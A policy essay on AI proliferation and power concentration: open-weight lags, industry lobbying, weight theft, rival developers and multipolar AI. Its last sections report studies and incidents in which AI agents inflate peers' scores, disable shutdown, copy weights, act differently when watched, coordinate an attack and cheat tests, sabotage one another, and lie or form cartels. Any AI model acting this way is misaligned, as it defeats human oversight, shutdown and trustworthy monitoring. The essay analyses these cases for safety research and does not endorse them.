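Some people conclude from these dangers that governments should keep dangerous models out of general circulation indefinitely, as they try to do with nuclear weapons. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner examines such a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The plan would track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models, and build in safeguards against misuse. She thinks such a regime, if pursued seriously for years, would both fail and damage people's freedom.

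Her reason is that training the best model of the day becomes more expensive over time, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheaper once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A rule about the frontier has to cover only a few enormous data centres. But a hacker needs only a fixed level of ability, so a rule meant to stop him must cover more and more people with smaller and smaller computers.

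Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Even so, preventing their spread has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough. Governments would then have to monitor landowners everywhere.

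In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Like Toner, they want society to put more effort into reducing the harm that a given level of AI diffusion would cause.

Toner would prepare for a dangerous capability during the adaptation window, the time between its first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Defenders could build the newest models' abilities into defensive software and help power grid operators improve their security. To protect against disease, they could screen synthetic DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these as examples of the scale of effort required.

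She accepts some restrictions and wants developers to keep the newest models private for a while, because that gives defenders more time to prepare. Better forecasts would also give them more time, since they could start before anyone had built the dangerous model.

Toner's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that good defences may not exist, especially against new pandemics, in which case non-proliferation might turn out to have been the only option. Toner replied that the models will spread anyway. This is a stronger argument against permanent control than against delay. If a defence takes five years to build, an imperfect restriction that postpones the danger by two years may still be very valuable.

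### Whether a few months are enough

The length of the window depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares the two on an index that combines many tests of ability. A later measurement, in its *Open-weight models*, covers only cyber ability.

| What the measurement covers | How far open weights trail |
|---|---|
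| General ability since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber ability, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Cyber ability through most of 2025 (AISI) | 6–10 months |

AISI concluded in July that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed to between four and seven months. Epoch AI's October figure makes it less clear that the gap is still narrowing. Its earlier average for general ability was three months, slightly shorter than the later figure. The safest conclusion is that defenders have months rather than years to prepare.

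A lag in months also does not measure how much more dangerous models become in that time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match those two between August and November. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

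A software company might be able to use a window this short. It can run a frontier model on its own code before criminals have anything comparable, fix the flaws the model finds, and send the fix to every customer. One fix can protect millions of machines and costs almost nothing to copy, but it only works if customers install it. A hospital or water company with old equipment may need years to change its systems, and Toner concedes that overhauling critical infrastructure may be extremely difficult.

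Most of these advantages reverse when the weapon is a pathogen. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei warns that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He says the defence would take years even in the best case, citing the American programme that rushed out COVID-19 vaccines. Defenders have to test a vaccine in trials, mass-produce it and give it to each person. The attacker may also be able to choose from many pathogens, and defenders would have to prepare for all of them.

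The spread of AI therefore favours defence where defenders can test their own systems first, distribute repairs easily, and survive the attacks they fail to stop. It favours attack where a weapon is quick to make and the remedy is slow. Most cyberattacks are closer to the first case and a deliberate pandemic is closer to the second, although an attack on a neglected power grid could also resemble the second.

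The number of developers affects this balance even when defenders have a head start. If attackers and defenders use the same model, the flaws it misses may stay hidden from both. But if a second developer releases a model with different strengths, attackers can use it to search for those flaws, so defenders have to check their systems with both models.

### The industry's letter and Anthropic's reply

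Whether openness helps defenders became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the arrival of Kimi K3 had surprised Silicon Valley and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Distillation here means copying American models by training on their outputs.

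On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the government not to prohibit open weights. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 corporate signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but Anthropic had not signed.

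The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that many teams can find and repair more flaws than a few. They also argue that closed models are not safe by default, since thieves can steal them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. (Their concern about concentrated corporate power is a separate argument.)

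Defenders do not always need open weights to have a comparable model, because they can pay for access to a closed one. But a closed model's safeguards can also hinder people with honest purposes. Alexander complains about how quickly Anthropic's Claude Fable refuses questions about biology. A security team that wants to simulate an attack may have the same trouble. An open model would remove this obstacle for both the team and attackers.

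Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He wrote that a rule against American businesses using Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disagreed with the letter about whether wide access would help defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and wanted developers to test this before release.

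Amodei therefore proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, and he thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too. He did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. The same test could still restrict open models more, because a closed developer can respond to a bad result by adding filters and monitoring users. Amodei mentioned new training methods that might make open models safer, but until such methods work, the only remedy for some failures may be to withhold the weights.

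Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones. It is therefore worth looking for independent evidence on whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, but there is very little for biology.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander expects that open weights will eventually prove too dangerous to continue, but he opposes campaigning for a ban now. He argues that governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, and sometimes too strongly, after the first one. He therefore thinks campaigners should press for early action only where acting after the first disaster would be too late. He considers a takeover by superintelligent AI such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win.

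He thinks misuse will give more warning. If criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, he expects governments to act long before the internet collapses. In biology, he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first sign might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, and he predicts that even this would panic a government into imposing a ban.

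The main objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that the first AI-assisted biological attack may be a large one. Bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no attack while AI is still only slightly helpful. Suppose terrorists attempt an attack once every two years on average, at random times, and AI takes one year to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in that year, and therefore no warning, is 61%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If it tripled their frequency, the chance of no warning would fall to 22%, which is still high when the next attack could kill millions. He also expects hacking alone to have alarmed governments by then.

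His argument is weakened further because a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave the old open weights in circulation. Waiting is safe only if the models released by then are too weak to support a much larger attack, and stay too weak as people learn to get more out of them. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking. An American ban also would not bind Chinese developers, who make the strongest open models.

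His argument is therefore much stronger for hacking, where attacks are frequent and most are survivable, than for biology, where the warning may never come. A government could, for example, decline to restrict open models over the risk of hacking but ban the publication of any model that gives substantial help with a pandemic pathogen.

### Stealing the weights

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose them to a thief. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the security of one merged project with that of several. A merger would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. The merged project would have more money for security than any one of the separate projects, and probably help from government specialists. RAND considers the highest standard of protection unlikely without such help.

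But some weaknesses grow with the size of a project rather than the number of projects. Every employee and every building is a possible way in, so a very large merged project could offer thieves more openings than several small ones combined. A merged project is also a more tempting target, so rival states might attack it sooner, before the new defences were ready. And a government could improve security at separate companies by giving all of them help or making high standards compulsory. Forethought concludes that the overall effect of merging on theft is unclear.

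A merger of developers is more likely to keep model weights from criminals and terrorists than from China. Forethought reasons that China has the resources to try harder when the target is more tempting, while a criminal gang might be unable to get in. If several developers have equally dangerous models, a gang can look for the one with the weakest security.

If anyone will be able to download a comparable open-weight model in four to seven months, such a gang would gain a head start of only that length by stealing a model today. That could still be long enough to do great damage, because defenders would be counting on those months to repair their systems. They would know about a public release, but they might not learn of a theft until someone used the model against them.

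## Rival developers as a check on abuse of power

Keeping a dangerous model away from thieves and criminals leaves it with the people who built it. They might use it to take power illegitimately, or a government might order them to. Better security would not help, because they already have the access that a thief would have to steal. OpenAI's founders hoped that rival developers would prevent this. Their argument has four steps:

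1. A developer with no serious rival could gain a decisive advantage and overpower everyone else.
2. Its leaders, or the government above them, might abuse that advantage.
3. A rival of similar strength could detect the abuse and resist it.
4. The rival would choose to do so.

People who fear concentrated power usually focus on the first two steps, which only show that a sole developer is dangerous. Whether another developer would make anyone safer depends on the other two steps.

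### How a lead could become decisive

Many companies have led their industries without being able to overpower anyone. AI might be different because it can do AI research. A developer whose systems take over its researchers' work could improve those systems faster, and the improved systems could then do even better research.

Automated research could make a lead of a few months matter far more than it does today. Suppose AI capability, measured on an invented scale, doubles every four months. A developer six months ahead is then 2.8 times as capable as its rival. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

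In their Forethought analysis of a merged Western project, Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about this but don't think it is inevitable. They suggest that a government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require the leader to sell other developers the weights of any model that took a tenth as much effective computing power to train as its best one. (Effective computing power takes account of better algorithms as well as more chips.) This second rule would limit the leader's advantage in capability, whereas requiring the leader to release models after six months would allow a 64-fold gap in the example above.

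They also doubt that rising costs will leave only one developer. If the total revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. These are reasons to expect more than one developer, but they do not guarantee that the second will be close behind the first.

### Why a sole developer might abuse its position

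Seizing a country normally requires many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to process paperwork, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse. AI could remove that obstacle by doing their work. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, imagines a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI tax officials who would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. He is a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity.

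An AI-enabled coup could happen in several ways. A president or chief executive could openly replace staff with systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person's interests while behaving normally in tests. Or a small group could keep the strongest systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else.

Hadshar and Davidson think that secret loyalties and exclusive access would both be easier to arrange in a single project. That project would have no competitor with similar systems and no commercial pressure to sell its best ones. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to find a secret loyalty.

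Exclusive access can begin with good intentions. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, it let a small coalition of organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws. That kept a dangerous tool from criminals, but it also gave the coalition a capability that everyone else lacked.

Some writers compare a sole AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even those who want to do good with it. Power might corrupt people by freeing them from depending on others who can criticise them, refuse to help or leave. People behave well partly because of that dependence. A project that expects to become this powerful may also attract people who want power for themselves.

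The same writers object to a sole project even if its leaders would always be kind, because everyone else would live at their mercy, like a slave with a kind master. Anyone who accepts this objection has a reason to want rivals, however unlikely abuse is. For people who don't accept it, the likelihood of abuse matters, and there is very little evidence about that, since no AI developer is known to have attempted a coup.

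### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compared how merging all Western AGI projects or keeping several would affect racing, power and security. They found the effect on security unclear, for the reasons given in the discussion of theft.

A merger of Western AI companies would end the race between them, but the benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the merged project could still race each other and regulation might have slowed the separate companies anyway. Rivalry also gives companies reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research.

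Merging American AI projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. If the country pooled its chips, it might gain a longer lead, which could let it pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large government project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they might find it hard to pause.

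Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any of the separate ones, and nobody with similar expertise would have a reason to expose its misconduct. Competing companies have to sell good products soon and cheaply, whereas a sole project could keep its best systems to itself, which would leave the rest of the world weaker. The project would also be closer to the government, because the president could give a single project more attention than each of several.

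A government could try to prevent these dangers by licensing the project's models to many companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers, and by forbidding the project to buy media companies or lobby politicians. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules less reliable than real competition, because a government can change its rules, whereas a company that stops selling loses its market. They have seen no plan that explains what would make the project obey the rules once it had become enormously powerful.

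Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because of this danger, but they stress how uncertain they are. They might be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation cannot restrain racing between separate companies, or if China turns out to be unable to speed up. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%, which is lower than many others believe. Someone who put it at 50% could agree with most of their analysis and still favour a merger, if a merger would make that catastrophe much less likely.

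Hadshar and Davidson's hope that regulators will restrain separate companies looks weaker than it did when they published their analysis in December 2024. More than a year later, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and blamed a lack of effective regulation. But Hadshar and Davidson also say that good governance matters more than the number of projects, and that one well-governed project would be better than several badly governed ones, and vice versa.

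### When another developer makes a takeover less likely

Each new developer might stop another from seizing power, but might also try to seize power itself. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of trying. A sole developer always succeeds if it tries, while a developer with rivals succeeds only if none of them stops it. The chance of at least one successful attempt is as follows.

| Number of developers | Each rival has a separate 50% chance of stopping an attempt | Each rival has a separate 20% chance | 50% chance that all rivals resist, otherwise none do |
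|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 9.8% | 11.9% |

A second developer reduces the danger only if it would stop at least about half of the first one's attempts to abuse power. Additional developers help if each adds a separate chance of resistance, but they increase the danger if they all tend to let the same attempts go ahead.

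These figures are invented, and they leave out deterrence. A leader who expects resistance may never try to abuse its power, so strong rivals could reduce the 5% itself, though weak ones would deter very little.

A rival developer needs four things to have a good chance of stopping an attempt to abuse power. It must be close enough in strength to the leader that the leader cannot overpower it. It must be independent of whoever is behind the abuse. It must be able to see what the other developer is doing, including with models that nobody outside the company can use. And it must have some means of acting on what it sees. A company has no army or police, so it would usually have to publish evidence, go to court, or offer its own AI to the authorities.

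### Three companies under one government

The leading American companies are the most evenly matched, often only a few months apart in capability. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said five of them were competing at the frontier. He said they had so far avoided an outcome that "vests all power and control in a single entity", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

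If the head of one company tried to seize power, rival companies could act as a check. They employ people who understand frontier models and might recognise the signs, and they could give the government systems of similar strength. But they would have limited knowledge of each other's work, because each company keeps its unreleased models secret.

Rival developers are a much weaker check on the government, because it has authority over all of them. A small example is the export-control order of June 2026, after which Anthropic switched off two models worldwide. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter to readers from that month, says the American government and Anthropic, among others, had shown they could restrict what others do with frontier models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the order to a ban on the printing press (TechCentral.ie, 2026). By August the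 British government was assessing how much losing access to American models would hurt the country, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Customers who lost Anthropic's models could turn to other American ones, but the same government could have restricted those too.

Rivalry can also make it harder for a company to refuse an improper order. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A company under such pressure knows that if it refuses, a competitor may accept, and the government needs only one supplier to agree. A sole supplier would have more bargaining power, though the government might respond by replacing the company's leaders.

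### Two hostile states

A foreign rival is far more independent of the US government than a domestic one. Washington cannot order Chinese developers to stand aside, and China has an army and nuclear weapons to resist with. But neither state can see much of what the other is doing. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei warns that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to the army and the security ministry.

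Amodei does not want China to be a check on the United States. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He therefore wants to deny China the advanced chips he thinks it needs to overtake the United States. Anthropic says China is close to the frontier because of talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation.

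Barak also wants the United States and its democratic allies to stay ahead, although he opposes concentrating power at home. This position makes sense if American institutions would restrain an American government that could overpower every other country, but then the check comes from those institutions rather than from a rival developer.

A foreign rival would also mainly protect itself. China has strong reasons to keep the United States from dominating it, but much less reason to stop an American president from using AI against Americans.

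Rough parity between hostile states may even cause a disaster. Barak describes a scenario in which terrorists use AI in an attack, and the American government panics and reserves new models for national security and AI companies' own research. Rumours spread about what these models can do, and China begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes before the other can catch up. In this scenario, each side fears the other's strength and knows too little about what the other can do to feel safe.

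Two states with equally good AI may still be unequal in other ways. In an interview announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to dominate space but not to use it.

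### Open models and who owns the chips

People who run open-weight models are harder for any one government to control, because copies of the weights are on many computers in many countries. But the best open models are currently four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If capability doubled every month, that lag would make the best closed models 16 to 128 times as capable as the best open ones.

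Amodei argues that publishing weights would not distribute power widely even without a lag. He wrote on X in August 2026 that AI tends to concentrate power because of scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve as developers put more resources into them. Open weights help somewhat, he said, but they shift power to whoever has the most chips, which mostly means the frontier developers and perhaps the companies that supply the hardware. He wrote this after the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company, a claim Anthropic called complete nonsense.

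A recent essay by James Tillman for Forethought strengthens this objection. Tillman explains that some newer models keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, far beyond the amount they used on any typical task in training. For example, a model might learn to solve problems with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word). An older model would gain nothing from more than that, but a newer one might still improve with a million or a billion. Tillman thinks developers have only begun to master this in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Where it works, a company that uses 10,000 times as much computing power as a volunteer with one computer may solve a problem that the volunteer cannot, even if both have identical model weights.

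LeCun and Sacks both objected to Amodei's position. According to TechFeed, LeCun argued that society needs AI systems with different values for the same reason it needs different newspapers and broadcasters. Sacks said that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn reports that Sacks dismissed the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that long queues for approval would hold the country back against China. Sacks also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition. Amodei answered that Anthropic favours rules that exempt smaller companies, and cited a California law with a threshold of $500 million.

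These replies do not solve the hardware problem. LeCun's argument is strongest against the danger of one company shaping what everyone reads and believes, because a fairly small computer can run a model that answers one person's questions. But a decisive advantage would come from running more AI researchers, hackers or weapons than anyone else, which takes a great many chips. Sacks gives a reason to distrust a central gatekeeper, but publishing a model's weights does not give anyone more hardware.

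Even so, open weights can protect people from a supplier. A country with data centres but no frontier developer could run a published model, and neither the US government nor Anthropic could switch it off.

Hardware also limits how independent a new frontier developer can be. CNAS warns that concentration in chips and models may get worse as companies buy up several stages of the supply chain and finance one another's purchases. A newcomer that rents its computers from a rival's main investor may not be free to oppose that rival.

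In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski proposes tackling the shortage of hardware directly through a research commons. Universities, companies, governments and donors would give independent scientists the computing power to work at the frontier. Konwinski takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and does not favour openness at all costs, but he objects that a few companies decide who may do frontier research and what kind. His example is a 2026 policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen a model's answers if a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the main problem was that the company believed the decision was its to make.

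Konwinski compares the choice with the early internet, which telecommunications and computing companies could have turned into a closed system. Engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee instead designed it so that anyone could build on it without permission. The comparison has a weakness, because copying an internet protocol costs almost nothing, while he puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions.

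He admits that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. It would therefore be too weak to resist a developer with a decisive advantage. It could still train experts who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them. They would help detect abuse, even if someone else had to stop it.

### Whether a rival would choose to resist

A rival that could resist a developer's abuse of power might prefer to make a deal with it. If three developers agreed to share power, everyone else would be nearly as helpless as if one developer held it all. Three developers can reach such a deal more easily than thirty, and the cost of computing keeps the number of developers small.

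Rivals might also fail to act because each hopes that another will. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose several developers learn of a plot, and any one of them can stop it by speaking out. Each would benefit if the plot failed, but whoever speaks out suffers a loss a quarter as large as that benefit, perhaps through lost contracts or retaliation.

If each developer would gain four times as much from a plot being exposed as it would lose by speaking out, a developer that alone knows of the plot will speak out. If two know, each is tempted to leave it to the other. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each does equally well by speaking out or staying silent, which happens when the other stays silent a quarter of the time. The chance that both stay silent is then one in sixteen, or about 6%. The same reasoning gives 12.5% with three developers and about 18% with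 five, so adding witnesses makes it less likely that anyone speaks out. Real developers are not identical, though, and the one with most to lose from the plot may speak out whatever the others do.

Cooperation on safety could make collusion easier. CNAS wants the American government to clarify when AI companies may coordinate and share information about safety without breaking antitrust law. Companies that meet regularly for this purpose could more easily slow down together, but they could also more easily strike a secret bargain. Publishing their agreements would reduce that danger.

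### Courts, legislatures and staff

Colleagues and courts can also check a developer's power, and may do so better than competitors. When Elon Musk sought control of OpenAI's planned company in 2017, two of his co-founders objected. Colleagues can see plans that a competitor would never hear about. Courts, unlike competitors, can order a company to hand over documents or stop what it is doing.

Amodei makes a similar point against people who equate regulation with concentrated power. He argues that courts protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does, even though courts can seem elitist and mobs spread power more widely. He thinks good institutions decentralise power because their decisions follow rules instead of one person's wishes.

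Barak is less confident in current institutions. The law does not yet account for what AI can do in surveillance or in making important decisions about huge numbers of people. Legislatures and courts have been slower to adapt to AI than the executive, so they may not be able to keep up with a president who uses it. Replacing officials with AI would also remove the people who might have refused an illegal order.

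One response is to build AI that would refuse such orders. Barak wants AI to have good character but thinks relying on it as the main defence would fail, because a model on a secret government network may know too little about the outside world to recognise a power grab. He also considers it undemocratic for a company to design a model that decides for itself when to leak secrets.

Barak would rather give courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens strong AI of their own. An AI monitor can read more documents than any team of investigators. It may also be safer to trust with secrets than a person, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. He therefore opposes measures that would reduce competition between providers or reserve the best models for a few people. He accepts narrow restrictions that address a specific, measurable risk.

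Rival developers could help check abuses of power even if they never confront one another. A legislature investigating a sole developer might have to use that developer's AI to examine the evidence. If there were a second developer, the legislature could use a system that the first did not control. An open-weight model running on the legislature's own computers might be good enough for some of this work.

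Courts and legislatures have to act while a company or government still depends on other people's cooperation. An investigation or lawsuit can take years, and a developer with a decisive advantage could ignore the verdict. By the time a capability gap has grown from 2.8-fold to 64-fold, the developer may no longer need that cooperation.

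## Whether many AI systems would restrain one another

A legislature that uses one developer's AI to investigate another developer relies on the AI as well as the people who built it. How AI systems treat each other matters more as they act more on their own. If one goes wrong, others of similar strength might report it or stop it. They might also help it, or fight it and do great damage.

### What would produce one dominant system or many

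The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future unipolar if one superintelligent system shapes it and multipolar if several do. They model the outcome as a contest between the first powerful system and the second, assuming that the first will try to disable any rival that could interfere with its plans. It can strike once it has spent a time A preparing an attack. The second system becomes able to act only after a lag L, and then needs a time D to prepare its defence. One system therefore ends up dominant if

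A < L + D.

If one AI system needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and a second system lags it by 15 days and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, the second is ready on day 18 and survives. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the second system has no chance to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that both the lag and the defence are likely to take longer than the attack. Either delay would be enough for one system to win.

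More developers make a multipolar future more likely, because the lag tends to shrink as more of them compete. A lead may also matter less than this simple version of the model implies. If a system improves itself by training a successor, and each round takes four months, a four-month lead puts the leader only one round ahead. A leader that could defeat any single rival might also lose to several that joined forces.

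### The argument for many systems

The science-fiction writer David Brin has argued that AI systems should hold each other to account, as competing lawyers, companies and politicians do. He calls this reciprocal accountability. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people could safely use several very powerful systems, with some checking the others' work, if the systems differ enough to make collusion difficult.

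Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a related argument that does not depend on most systems being trustworthy. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its goals match those of humanity. If one system dominates, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are a great many systems, about a tenth will be aligned, and people might survive as the weaker members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

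How much having many AI systems helps depends on how many aligned ones people need as allies. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least five are aligned is 98%, but the chance that at least twenty are is only 0.2%. Many systems are therefore far safer than one if five allies are enough, but riskier than one if people need twenty.

The argument also assumes that whether one system is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If all 100 come from the same training method and are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of a good outcome falls back to 10%. Running many copies of one model may therefore be no safer than running a single copy.

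### Whether AI agents report or shield one another

The best-known experiment on this question is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues (2026). They gave an AI model office tasks at a fictional company in which doing the work faithfully would get another model, its "peer", shut down. In one task, the model graded 20 of the peer's answers, which were bad enough that an honest score meant shutdown. In another, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close, and the file containing the peer's weights was too old to be included. The instructions never mentioned protecting the peer, and the model learned only how well the two had worked together before.

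All eight models tested sometimes protected a peer AI model by inflating its score, switching off the shutdown mechanism, copying its weights elsewhere, or behaving properly only when they seemed to be under observation. They did this even for peers that had been uncooperative, though more often for cooperative ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives some of the highest rates. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when a peer was present, and in 1% when it was alone.

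Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Open refusal is still disobedience, but the person in charge knows about it and can reassign the task.

Dawn Song, who led the research, warned that companies already use AI to monitor AI, and that this oversight fails if the monitor hides the other system's mistakes. Some critics replied that the experiment's design might explain the results, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). Google DeepMind had found that models almost never schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team does not know why the models act this way, but role-playing is one possible explanation.

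*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern in most scenarios but not always the same rates. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published figures by more than 20 percentage points. When the original team reran the model, its results had also changed, so the 99.7% should not be taken as a stable property of the model.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against AI systems being loyal to their own kind, and makes it less likely that the behaviour is a first step towards uniting against people. The models are no better as monitors, though, because a supervisor that is too lenient with everyone still fails to report a system that has gone wrong.

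Models sometimes report wrongdoing. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* describes staged cases of misconduct in which models could contact outsiders, such as a regulator, although nobody had told them to. How often they did so varied widely between model families. A group of systems from different developers is therefore more likely to include one that reports misconduct, though that system might also raise more false alarms.

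### A thousand copies on a message board

About 700 AI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, but that found a way to communicate on a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical. They joined partly because they expected it to help the group cheat on its test, and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

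A passage quoted under the copy of the investigation on the forum LessWrong shows that at least one agent concluded that another's activity was malicious and refused to take part. But refusing to join an attack does not stop it, and Anderson wrote in August, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group.

This was a poor test of Brin's and Drexler's proposals, because the agents were hardly independent. About 95% were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of those that found the board were probably already looking for a way to cheat. Anderson adds that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests, and that the company thinks its training of agents to take orders from other agents played an important part in what happened. The case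 does show that additional copies of a model can help one another cheat instead of restraining one another.

Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. The investigators, however, had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read millions of words of records in six days. They noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

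A second developer could supply a monitor that was trained differently, which may be the most practical benefit of having several developers. Developers' secrecy towards their rivals is an obstacle to this.

### When the systems fight instead

Giving systems different goals makes them less likely to collude but more likely to fight. Anthropic tested this by putting several Claude agents to work on the same software with conflicting instructions, such as translating the program into different programming languages. According to Anderson, the agents often tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with malware that copied itself, even though the goals were trivial and nobody had told them to fight. Anthropic says today's agents work well when one can treat another as a tool, but struggle with lasting peers that have their own goals.

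Training can push the behaviour either way. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to stop other agents from exploiting Claude. It left that training out of a later model, and the behaviour disappeared. A cartel combines both dangers, since its members compete with each other and cooperate against their customers.

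In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied agents that compete for shared resources or pass work to one another, and found failures that no single agent's behaviour explains. Developers may miss such failures if each tests only its own systems.

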